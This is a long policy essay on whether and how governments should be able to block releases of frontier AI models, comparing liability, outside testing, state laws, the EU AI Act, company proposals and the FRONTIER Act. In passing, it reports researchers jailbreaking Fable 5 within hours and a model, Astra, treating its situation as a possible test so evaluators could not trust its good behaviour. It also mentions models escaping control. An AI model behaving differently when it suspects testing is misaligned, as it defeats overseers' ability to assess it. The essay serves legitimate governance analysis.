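People who use a chatbot can weigh its risks for themselves, but a patient whose hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted attack did not choose to take that risk. The law usually deals with harm to bystanders through liability, which gives a company a reason to prevent damage it would have to pay for.

Liability works only if the company can pay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, so the expected damage is $50 billion. A developer worth $500 billion cannot lose more than that, so its expected liability is only

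1% × $500 billion = $5 billion.

If the developer expects a profit of $20 billion, it will release the model, but society will lose overall unless users gain another $30 billion. A court may also be unable to find out which model an attacker used, and compensation cannot undo deaths. The risk to bystanders therefore supports blocking a release that could cause a catastrophe, but for smaller harms it supports only liability, perhaps with compulsory insurance.

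The developer's conflict of interest is a reason for outside testing and for publishing the results. After the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic stressed that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. Transformer reports that AISI researchers got past the model's safeguards within hours and came close to a universal jailbreak within a few days. Both accounts can be true, but they leave different impressions. An independent tester who publishes the results can correct a developer's one-sided summary without any power over the release.

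Competition is a reason for a rule that binds every developer. Two developers may both prefer that both wait a month rather than that neither does. But each would gain customers by launching while the other waits, and lose them by waiting while the other launches, so without a common rule both launch.

Recent events partly support this. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

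In another essay in September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI reported that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". But Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators, which Altman pledged to match, and neither promised to slow down alone. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety concerns.

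Companies sometimes hold models back despite competition, however. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public two months after it dropped the pledge, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, although no law required either decision. Both companies had other strong models on sale, so waiting hurt them less than it would hurt a company that had fallen behind. A rule therefore matters most for developers that are trying to catch up.

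Even so, a common rule does not require officials to decide about each model. A law could require every developer to pass the same published tests, or to give defenders the same number of weeks with a new model before its public release.

The claim that acceptable risk is a value judgement is hard to dispute. Suppose two experts agree that a model would help defenders repair 10,000 flaws and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping somebody cause a long blackout. They can still disagree about whether to release it, and no further test would settle their disagreement. OpenAI made this kind of judgement when it decided what its Preparedness Framework should count as severe harm.

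In remarks quoted by thezvi, Dean Ball, who served in the Trump administration, argues that political institutions should decide how safe is safe enough. Technical bodies overseen by government would then work out how to measure whether a model meets that standard. On this view, private auditors could still apply the standard.

A power to block a model's release is therefore justified only if several of the premises hold together. The possible harm must be too large to compensate for or impossible to reverse, as when a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model. The body that decides must also answer to the public. For most other faults, liability and outside tests with published results would be enough. Amodei's proposal roughly fits this pattern, since it limits the power to four catastrophic risks.

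### Whether officials know enough and act fast enough

Regulators rarely know as much about a product as its makers. Amodei concedes this, citing the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily.

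Anthropic has had the same difficulty with its own safety policy. Amodei writes that with a fixed list of requirements, 95% of the effort may well go into those that turn out to matter very little, while some of the biggest dangers are missing from the list. A law is much harder to correct than a company's own policy.

The interventions of June 2026 drew further criticism. Technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) complained of "random unqualified officials banning and unbanning products". Ball wrote in his essay for the Foundation for American Innovation that even the administration did not seem to know what standards a company would have to meet before officials were comfortable with it releasing a Mythos-class model.

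In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) support government approval of frontier models but warn that US agencies' ordinary procedures may be too slow for such a fast-changing field. Delay also costs companies money. Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that AI companies earn back their costs in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink. If that period lasts six months, a 30-day review takes up about a sixth of it, and the 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 took up about 7%.

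Supporters reply that a regulator can require developers to produce evidence, and judge whether it is good enough, without knowing how to build a model. Amodei would allow testing by either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Using private organisations would let the government draw on experts it cannot afford to employ. It would also create a conflict of interest if developers chose and paid their own testers, because a lenient tester would attract more business. The government could avoid this by assigning the testers itself and paying them from a levy on all large developers.

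Testing before release need not take long, either. Mowshowitz writes in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that testing by CAISI has not appreciably slowed releases. But those tests had no consequences when he wrote. Once a failed test can stop a product, companies will dispute the results, and that takes time.

Waiting until officials know more has its own risks. Mark and Scher point out that governments have usually regulated after a disaster. The United States, for example, created its Federal Aviation Administration in response to a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Mowshowitz argues that when a technology improves exponentially, a rule can only come too early or too late. That is overstated, since a law can start by requiring disclosure and add a power to block releases when tests improve, but it is a fair warning against waiting for certainty.

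The objection about expertise is strong against detailed rules and open-ended reviews, but much weaker against rules limited to a short list of severe dangers that outsiders can already test for. Cyber ability is the clearest example, because AISI and others can measure whether a model completes an attack. The tests for loss of control are much poorer. Astra often treated its situation as a possible test, which left outside evaluators unsure how to interpret its good behaviour. Both officials and the company would be guessing if they used those results to decide whether to release a model.

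### Whether the rules would protect the largest companies

When a market leader asks for regulation, its competitors suspect that it wants to keep them out. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected Amodei's essay to bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to secure its dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. Mowshowitz quotes a member of the Abundance Institute, which opposes a pre-approval system, who predicts that such a system would slow deployment, raise barriers to entry and move power from innovators to regulators.

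A mandatory review would burden small companies more than large ones if it cost them the same amount. A hypothetical $20 million review would take 0.1% of annual revenue from a company earning $20 billion and 4% from one earning $500 million. A start-up with no revenue would need investors willing to pay for the review before knowing whether the company could sell its product.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary published under the same title as the essay, answers this objection with exemptions. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Most start-ups would be exempt, and the costs would fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals, which weakens the charge that Anthropic wants to burden small competitors.

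But the exemptions create a safety problem, because a small company could make a dangerous model by fine-tuning somebody else's open weights, which needs relatively little computing power. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, lists several such weaknesses in a computing-power threshold. Developers can arrange training to stay below it, more efficient methods make it outdated, and work after the main training can change what a model does without crossing it. She would use computing power only as a first screen, followed by tests for dangerous abilities. A small company whose model failed those tests would face the same rules as a large one and bear the costs that the exemptions were meant to spare it.

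Some of the suspicion of Anthropic comes from its conduct. It built safeguards into Fable 5 to stop customers from using the model to develop frontier AI, although its own researchers relied on the model for that work. It hid these safeguards from users at first and disclosed them only after widespread anger. The company cited national security. Transformer quotes an observer who noted that what a company does out of sincere concern for safety often looks exactly like what it would do to entrench its power.

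Outsiders cannot know Anthropic's motives, and knowing them would not show whether the proposal is good. A rule that serves the company's interest may still be worth having if it also serves the public's. Any conflict between the two should appear in the rule's text, for example in a threshold that covers a rival but not Anthropic. The secret framework of 2026 probably protects large companies more than a published law would. Neil Chilson, another policy commentator quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that arbitrary, informal decisions favour insiders and can be worse than formal rules.

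### Whether foreign and open-weight developers make it pointless

A US law cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. In *The Anthropic "Fable" Saga Proves* (2026), Schneier assumes that other leading models are at most a few months behind Anthropic's and that open models are less than a year behind. He concludes that a ban can at best delay the problem. According to a *New York Times* report quoted by Mowshowitz, executives also told officials that too much oversight would slow American companies in their competition with China.

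But delay can be valuable because it gives defenders a head start. In his newsletter, thezvi, Mowshowitz argues that defenders are in trouble even when attackers have the same model, because attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish their repairs. Defenders need a better model than attackers have for a while, although Project Glasswing showed that repairs can still be slow.

Mowshowitz quotes a remark that the United States now restricts its frontier models more than China restricts its own. He replies that Chinese models are less capable, and that China restricts them more than the United States restricted its models when they were equally capable. If governments base their rules on what models can do, the country with the most capable models will have the strictest rules for a time.

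Rivals' progress reduces the misuse risk added by releasing a model, but not the risk of accidents. If a model attacks outside systems during an ordinary task, it causes harm regardless of what other models exist. If a company deploys a million unreliable agents on the internet, the accidents they cause are in addition to everyone else's.

A block on misuse grounds should therefore end, or at least come up for review, when a comparable model becomes available elsewhere. That possibility also gives supporters of blocking a reason to seek international agreement. OpenAI has proposed an international organisation, while Amodei prefers a coalition of democracies that would coordinate their rules, share chips and deny them to adversaries. Neither plan would bind developers in China unless their government joined, and Amodei's would deliberately put pressure on those outside it. A domestic power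 to block could take effect sooner than either plan, but it will probably gain months rather than years.

### Whether review before release restricts speech

The US First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, stopping speech before anyone has heard it. A rule requiring companies to get permission before releasing a language model could look like prior restraint. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* describes two theories from critics of SB 1047, a failed California bill. One is that a model's weights are like computer code, which is speech, and the other is that the model's answers are protected speech.

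The theory that code is speech goes back to the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He needed the State Department's permission to share it, and the department refused. A district court held that his paper and source code were both speech, as Lawfare recounts.

Mark and Scher doubt that this protects weights. They point out that the appeals court treated source code, which people read and discuss, differently from object code, which only instructs a machine. On their reading, the human-written algorithms that train a model are probably protected, but people don't discuss ideas by exchanging trillions of parameters. However, Bernstein is not binding precedent, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

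A model's answers are harder to classify. Salib (2024) argues that they are not protected speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect them at least when a person uses a model to say something, and note that the Supreme Court also recognises the rights of listeners. The lawyer Preston Byrne, quoted by thezvi, goes further, arguing that the user is both speaker and listener and that a law limiting how people use a language model therefore regulates expression.

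Even if courts accept that releasing a model involves speech, the government may still be able to restrict it. Mark and Scher distinguish an outright ban on publication from a licensing scheme. To justify a ban, the government must prove that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. It failed to meet that test in 1971, when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing secret papers about the Vietnam War. A district court did stop a magazine from printing an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb, but the case ended after a newspaper published similar material.

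A licensing scheme can survive if it has four safeguards:

- clear standards for granting or refusing a licence;
- a prompt decision;
- access to a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

If the rules don't depend on the content of a model's output, even these safeguards may be unnecessary. Courts then ask only whether a rule is substantially related to an important public interest, and Mark and Scher think that preventing disasters would qualify. A test of whether a model breaks out of its environment might count as independent of content, but a test of whether it gives instructions for a biological weapon concerns what its answers contain. For the second test, a court would probably require a compelling interest and a rule that restricts no more speech than necessary. In 2010 the Supreme Court accepted the fight against terrorism as a compelling interest, without proof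 that an attack was imminent.

Mark and Scher conclude that licensing could survive in court. But they start from the view that restricting dangerous models is in the public interest, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worries about catastrophic risks from AI. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, the institute presents their paper as a starting point.

A government that chooses a milder rule, such as required disclosure, to avoid a First Amendment challenge might face one anyway. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block AB 2013, a California law that requires disclosures from AI developers. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law but warned that xAI might still win its free-speech claim, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

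The free-speech objection is stronger against the informal reviews of 2026 than against licensing in general. If a court found that releasing a model is speech, it would look for clear standards and a route to judicial review, and the request to limit GPT-5.6 had neither. The government could answer that a company that agrees to a request has not been restrained. A law passed by Congress would be easier to defend, and Mark and Scher think one is necessary in any case, because courts are unlikely to let an agency claim such an important power without clear authority.

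A victory for free speech in court could also lead to harsher rules. Mowshowitz predicts that if judges stopped the government from controlling how people use a model, the government would instead try to prevent companies from training it or to restrict who could obtain it.

### Whether a government would favour its friends

A government with power over releases can help companies it likes and hurt companies it does not. The Center for American Progress gives hypothetical examples. Officials could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse the Democrats. A president could hold up one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Officials could also demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release.

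None of this is known to have happened. The think tank, a strong critic of President Trump, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It argues that outsiders cannot tell whether the action was legitimate. According to the law firm Steptoe, even Ball could not say whether the order against Fable 5 was "lawfare against Anthropic" or extreme caution about national security. Either explanation was plausible, given the government's earlier dispute with Anthropic.

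The usual remedy is an independent regulator whose leaders the president cannot dismiss at will. While Fable 5 was still offline, the Supreme Court made that much harder by ruling 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss the heads of such agencies, with an exception for the Federal Reserve. Ben Rossen, a commentator quoted by thezvi, points out that the ruling would apply to any new commission able to license AI training, restrict deployment or impose penalties. Congress could create such a commission, but it could not stop a president from dismissing its leaders over their decisions.

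Other safeguards therefore matter more. Amodei wants the law to limit the power to the four named risks and to protect against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Center for American Progress asks for mandatory disclosure, access to courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule a restriction. Private testers would also help. If a model had passed a published test, officials who blocked it would have to explain why, and a president would find it harder to replace the test results than the officials.

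Favouritism is also possible when companies decide. Anthropic chose which firms could use Mythos Preview to search their own systems, and OpenAI decides who may use Astra's full cyber abilities. Transformer calls such decisions a new form of power and says neither a private company nor the state is obviously suited to hold it. Amodei similarly concludes that neither can safely have full control and that each needs checks. But a government can fine or prosecute a company that defies it, so its abuses of power are harder to escape than a company's.

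Evans mocks safety advocates for spending years asking for restrictions and then objecting when they arrived. The charge is partly fair, since anyone who proposes a new state power should expect officials they distrust to use it. But advocates can ask for a power under law without welcoming every use of force against a developer. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the new licensing regime in its subtitle as "not the one anyone asked for".

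### Governmental and democratic decisions

The argument that governments should decide depends on accountability, and not every government decision is accountable. Americans elected the president whose officials limited GPT-5.6, so those officials have a better claim to act for the public than a company does. But voters cannot punish or reward officials for a decision they know nothing about, so a secret decision by the executive is not clearly democratic.

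De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable. In her view, published thresholds, fixed time limits, legible outcomes and accountability distinguish governance from mere discretion. OpenAI's own procedure can be judged by the same criteria as the government's.

| Test | US government's reviews in 2026 | OpenAI's review of its own models |
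|---|---|---|
| Published thresholds | No: the government keeps its cyber test and its framework secret | Yes, though deciding whether a model has reached them takes judgement |
| Fixed time limits | In part: up to 30 days of access, with no rule for what follows | No |
| Legible outcomes | No: OpenAI reported a "green light" that the White House denied giving | In part: system cards explain releases, but OpenAI gave no figures for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra |
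| Accountability | Weak: a court can review a formal order, but hardly an informal request | Internal: the chief executive decides, and the board can reverse the decision |

OpenAI is more open than the government, which weakens the case for transferring the decision to the government as it now operates. But OpenAI is no more accountable, because its leaders answer to a board and investors, not to the people a dangerous model might harm. Publishing the government's rules would be a much smaller reform than making a company answer to the public.

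A government can keep its test methods secret and still publish other parts of its review process. De Mooy points to export controls, under which the government has for decades published technical limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while classifying its assessment methods. For AI, officials could publish which kinds of ability trigger a review and keep the test questions secret. A developer should be able to predict before it finishes training whether its model will need a review.

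She would also require every review to end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed delay to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. Officials would give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to another authority. If officials didn't decide in time, the developer could release the model, so that a delay couldn't become a block.

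Under release by default, a developer could answer questions slowly and wait for the deadline, or an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through because it had not finished its review. A better rule would count the time for review only from when the developer had supplied everything on a published list, and would allow one short extension with written reasons. Nobody can recall open weights, so arguably they should be released only after the agency has made a decision.

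De Mooy's tests concern procedure, not how much risk the public would accept. Polls about worry don't measure that either. In June 2026 Transformer reported a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which half of Americans feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work, but that fear is weak evidence of whether they would trust a company, an agency or a court to approve a model. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence and deliberate, could recommend how much risk to tolerate for a given benefit. It would be too slow to rule on individual models, but its recommendations could inform the limits that Congress sets.

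Voters also need regular information about the system to judge it. De Mooy asks for yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, along with prompt notice of any restriction. If officials repeatedly failed to report, De Mooy would have the review system expire unless Congress renewed it. Transformer reported in June that the national cyber director had asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, though the centre later published results for the Chinese model Kimi K3.

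## Laws and proposals: who tests, who can stop a release, and on what grounds

The United States has no law written to let a public body stop the release of a dangerous AI model. The Commerce Department had to use export controls to take Fable 5 offline, and reviews under Executive Order 14409 are voluntary. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but these rely on disclosure, audits and fines. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can have a model taken off the EU market.

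OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed a federal system in June 2026, and members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Dean Ball had earlier proposed that private bodies certify developers. In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The table compares these designs, with thresholds given as the number of computing operations used to train a model.

| Design | Who is covered | Who tests, and when | Who can stop a release, and on what grounds | Appeal | Use inside the company |
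|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws (California, New York, Illinois) | In California, developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue; the others are similar | The developer, before release; Illinois adds yearly audits from 2028 | Nobody; the state can seek fines | A court decides on fines | California requires reports on its risks |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations | The developer; the Commission can also test | The Commission, for breaches or serious systemic risk | EU courts | Largely exempt before the model reaches the market |
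| OpenAI's blueprint | The "most capable" models; no threshold given | CAISI, before release | Nobody; the developer waits for CAISI only until a legal deadline | None described | Periodic outside assessments |
| Anthropic's framework | Developers above 10²⁵ operations and $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | The developer, and regularly an outside evaluator | An agency or a court, for four listed violations | Fast court review | Included in risk reports |
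| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger ones | The developer; licensed verifiers keep assessing the largest | The Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | A hearing, then a federal court | An order can halt it |
| Ball's private certification | Developers that opt in | A private body licensed by the government | Nobody; an uncertified developer loses liability protection | Depends on the law | Depends on the certifier's standards |
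| White House accord | The six companies that signed | The company and an external auditor | The company | None | Controls apply during training too |

### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, give state officials summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

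According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the reasoning behind SB 53 is that legislators who act too early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. The law therefore makes companies produce evidence that can inform later laws, and lets public bodies check the companies' claims.

SB 53 does not let California stop a release. The state's attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, an amount that a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in every 26 minutes. The state has some indirect influence because companies must follow the frameworks they publish. A company that has promised not to release a model without certain safeguards would break the law by doing so. But it can change the promise, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Enforcing companies' own promises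 also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and works in much the same way. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version leaves out this ban. According to Tam's *United States*, Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits of compliance from 2028. An auditor can find that a company broke the rules but cannot make it withdraw a model. Tam also describes a narrower Connecticut law on whistleblowers and internal reporting of risks.

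### What the European Commission can do

Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but does not need permission to release the model.

The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model directly or through independent experts. Where necessary, it can require a developer to follow the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It has had these powers since 2 August 2026, and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

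This is the strongest power in any of the enacted laws, but the Commission will mostly use it after release, when it has evidence of a problem. A recall cannot bring back published weights, and a recalled model could stay on sale outside the EU. The act also largely exempts testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it would probably not have prevented an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face.

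### OpenAI's blueprint: a compulsory test without a veto

OpenAI published a plan for a federal law on 2 June 2026, the day President Trump signed his executive order. The plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would make CAISI a permanent institution and, once it had enough staff and expertise, require the most capable models to pass through it before public release. OpenAI wanted a civilian agency in charge of testing, whereas the White House had chosen the National Security Agency (SiliconANGLE, *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*, 2026).

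CAISI would test what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. It could recommend changes, but it would not "approve or block deployments". The developer would make the final decision and publish CAISI's findings with its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI also writes that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must determine the rules and safeguards for AI. Its plan only partly follows that principle, because elected representatives would decide what a company has to test and disclose but could not hold back a model that failed the tests.

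In a critique also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) calls this the point where "mandatory" becomes closer to "advisory". She accepts that disclosure combined with liability could work for most risks, but considers it the weakest part of the plan for catastrophes, because neither publishing a warning nor suing afterwards would prevent the harm. A published warning would still put some pressure on a developer, since ignoring it would weaken the developer's defence in a lawsuit.

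Because of the deadline, whether a model is tested before release depends on CAISI's capacity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each release four covered models a year and one CAISI team needs 30 days per model. The team can finish about 12 of the 20 evaluations, so about eight models could be released without one. A second team would solve the problem if releases were evenly spaced, but competitors often launch within days of each other. Khan suggests extending a missed deadline for a limited time instead of automatically letting the developer release the model.

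In the blueprint, OpenAI also proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. This would give developers a reason to wait if CAISI missed its deadline, because they could release a model but might not be able to sell it to the government.

The plan would also preempt, or override, state laws on the same risks. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presented the California, New York and Illinois laws as steps towards a common baseline. OpenAI wants Congress to turn that baseline into a national law and add federal testing. Khan objects that Congress can remove the state laws at once, but CAISI would need years to develop some of the tests. Developers could therefore be free of the state rules before the federal ones worked.

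Khan also questions whether the country needs a new industry of private assessors for only about five frontier developers. Government staff could assess so few companies themselves, possibly sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest. This seems right for tests that need classified information. But private assessors would be useful if the government had a political dispute with one of the companies, as it did with Anthropic.

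### Anthropic's framework: several ways to stop a model

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published on 10 June, Anthropic (2026) makes firm proposals about testing and disclosure but offers only a range of options for blocking a model. Quartz described the position more definitely that month, reporting that Anthropic wanted the government to have legal authority to block or delay dangerous releases.

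A developer would be covered if it met the computing threshold and one of the two financial thresholds. It would have to test its models for the four dangers in Amodei's essay. It would publish a system card with each significantly more capable or less protected model, and a report on its overall risks at least every six months.

The developer would also have to engage at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the uncensored reports, have access to the most capable models, and publish a review stating where it disagreed with the developer. To stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator, an agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign the top-rated ones in high-stakes cases.

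An agency could then act in four situations:

- The developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment, or the evaluator's, found that its models pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards.

The agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrected the problem. In extreme cases, it could restrict models already in use. Legislators could limit these powers by requiring the agency to go to court for every penalty, allowing it to act only in the four situations, or giving developers a quick appeal.

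The rule on time and access would address a weakness in outside testing. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra and could conclude little about the model's alignment from the results. If Apollo had been the required evaluator, an agency could have barred OpenAI from releasing its next covered model until the company allowed a proper evaluation.

But the framework does not require outside approval before each release. The agency would rely on system cards, which companies publish when they release a model, and on periodic reviews by evaluators. A dangerous model could therefore be in use before anyone outside the company had judged it. Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests a stricter rule, since a new type of airliner needs approval before it carries passengers. An evaluation after release would come too late for models whose weights a developer plans to publish.

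Confining the agency to the four situations would also prevent it from acting when a qualified evaluator with enough access found no significant risk, even if the agency disagreed. This would protect developers from officials who dislike them, but it would also stop officials from acting on classified information the evaluator never saw, for example about foreign spies with access to a model. A reasonable compromise would let the agency act on such information for a few weeks, after which a judge cleared to see the evidence would have to approve any extension.

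### The FRONTIER Act and emergency orders

The most developed bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They began in June with a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, then split it up and put the rules on catastrophic risk into the FRONTIER Act. The longer draft would have required licensed auditors to check large developers every six months and given CAISI $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That is $100 million a year, nearly seven times CAISI's current $15 million.

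The bill has three tiers, and each higher tier adds duties to those of the tier below. The financial thresholds cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Threshold, in addition to training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report on each new or substantially changed model |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit, register with the government |
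| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed private verifier to keep assessing whether the company reduces catastrophic risk enough |

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough when a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains, which is an unusual standard. A private verifier would have to decide this, although it is a value judgement rather than a technical one. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license verifiers and approve their methods. It would be more democratic if the Under Secretary also had to publish how much risk is acceptable.

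A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or use inside the company. An order could also be limited to certain users, purposes or means of access. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the process has these limits:

1. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the risk is too urgent.
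2. The provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding.
3. Each order must give its basis and the conditions for lifting it.
4. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, in which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington.
5. Congress receives a copy of every order.

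The Commerce Department met few of these conditions when it took Fable 5 offline. Lutnick gave no reason in his letter, which other agencies had not reviewed. Under the bill, he would have had to explain the danger and say what Anthropic must do to end the restrictions. He could also have restricted Fable 5's use for cyber work and left it available for other uses.

The bill might not have protected Anthropic from the shutdown, which lasted less than three weeks, within the 45 days a provisional order allows. A provisional order followed by a final one could keep a model offline for 135 days. If Ball is right that developers earn back their costs in the few months after release, a delay that long could ruin a model commercially even if a court later ruled for the developer.

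Lutnick might also have avoided the bill's procedure. Any federal official would have to use it to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but officials could give another reason. If they were concerned about access by a China-linked group, as Semafor reported, they might still have relied on export controls.

Several other details would matter in practice:

- **Imminence.** The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Read literally, the risk must exist now, but the harm could be years away. A court might read it more narrowly.
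- **Comparable models.** The bill excludes information that people can already find in public, but only if the source is not itself an AI model of this kind. This could have weakened Anthropic's defence that other models could reproduce Amazon's results. Anthropic could have pointed to another clause, which covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help is "not publicly available".
- **Thresholds.** The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, although better methods may reduce the computing needed for a dangerous model. Anthropic's framework anticipates this and suggests eventually adding a threshold based on abilities.
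- **Incidents.** The bill counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident. Anthropic's definition requires that the loss of control caused death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face would more clearly qualify under the bill.

The AI Kill Switch Act, also introduced in July, would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, according to Benedetto and Lewis (2026) in *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*. A developer could shut down a model it hosts, but not copies of published weights. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn's draft from March would require audits of high-risk systems for political discrimination, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Such audits have a different purpose from preventing catastrophes, and they come close to the political pressure on models' answers that critics of government control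 fear.

### Anthropic's second proposal

By November, Anthropic had privately sent members of Congress its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. The department would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Automated research, the fourth risk in the June framework, would not be grounds for halting a model.

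The draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June, Anthropic had said Congress should do this only if it passed a rigorous federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. The framework offered several options for enforcement, so people can disagree about whether the draft meets that test. But the draft gives the government less power than the framework's strongest option, under which an agency could impose penalties itself.

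*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, calling the draft "astonishingly bad". The piece's author, thezvi, had not yet read the full text but suspected that Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than of the government being unable to enforce them against everyone. Charlie Bullock, also quoted there, thought the bill reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in its emergency and rulemaking powers. He noted that a president could also abuse these powers most easily against a company he disliked.

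Anthropic had good reason to worry about such abuse after June. Requiring a judge's approval is a sensible safeguard, and judges can issue temporary orders quickly in urgent cases. Proof is the harder problem, because a department that must show a court a near-term risk of mass casualties could rarely stop a model before release, when the evidence is test results and nobody has been hurt.

### Certifying developers, or regulating them as companies

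In 2025, Ball proposed a voluntary certification system for AI developers. A legislature would authorise a government body to license private certifiers, and each certifier would set standards for safety and security. A developer that met the standards would receive a certificate and protection from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misused its models. It would lose both if it later fell short. The government could revoke the licence of a certifier that did its job badly.

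Nobody in this system could block a release. A developer would join only if protection from lawsuits was worth more than the cost of meeting the standards. Suppose it expected a 5% chance each year of paying $1 billion in damages, or $50 million a year on average. It would accept a certificate costing $20 million but not one costing $80 million. A developer that thought courts would rarely trace an attack to its model would have little reason to join. Competition between certifiers could also lower the standards. The threat of lawsuits is weak anyway for catastrophes whose damages no company could pay.

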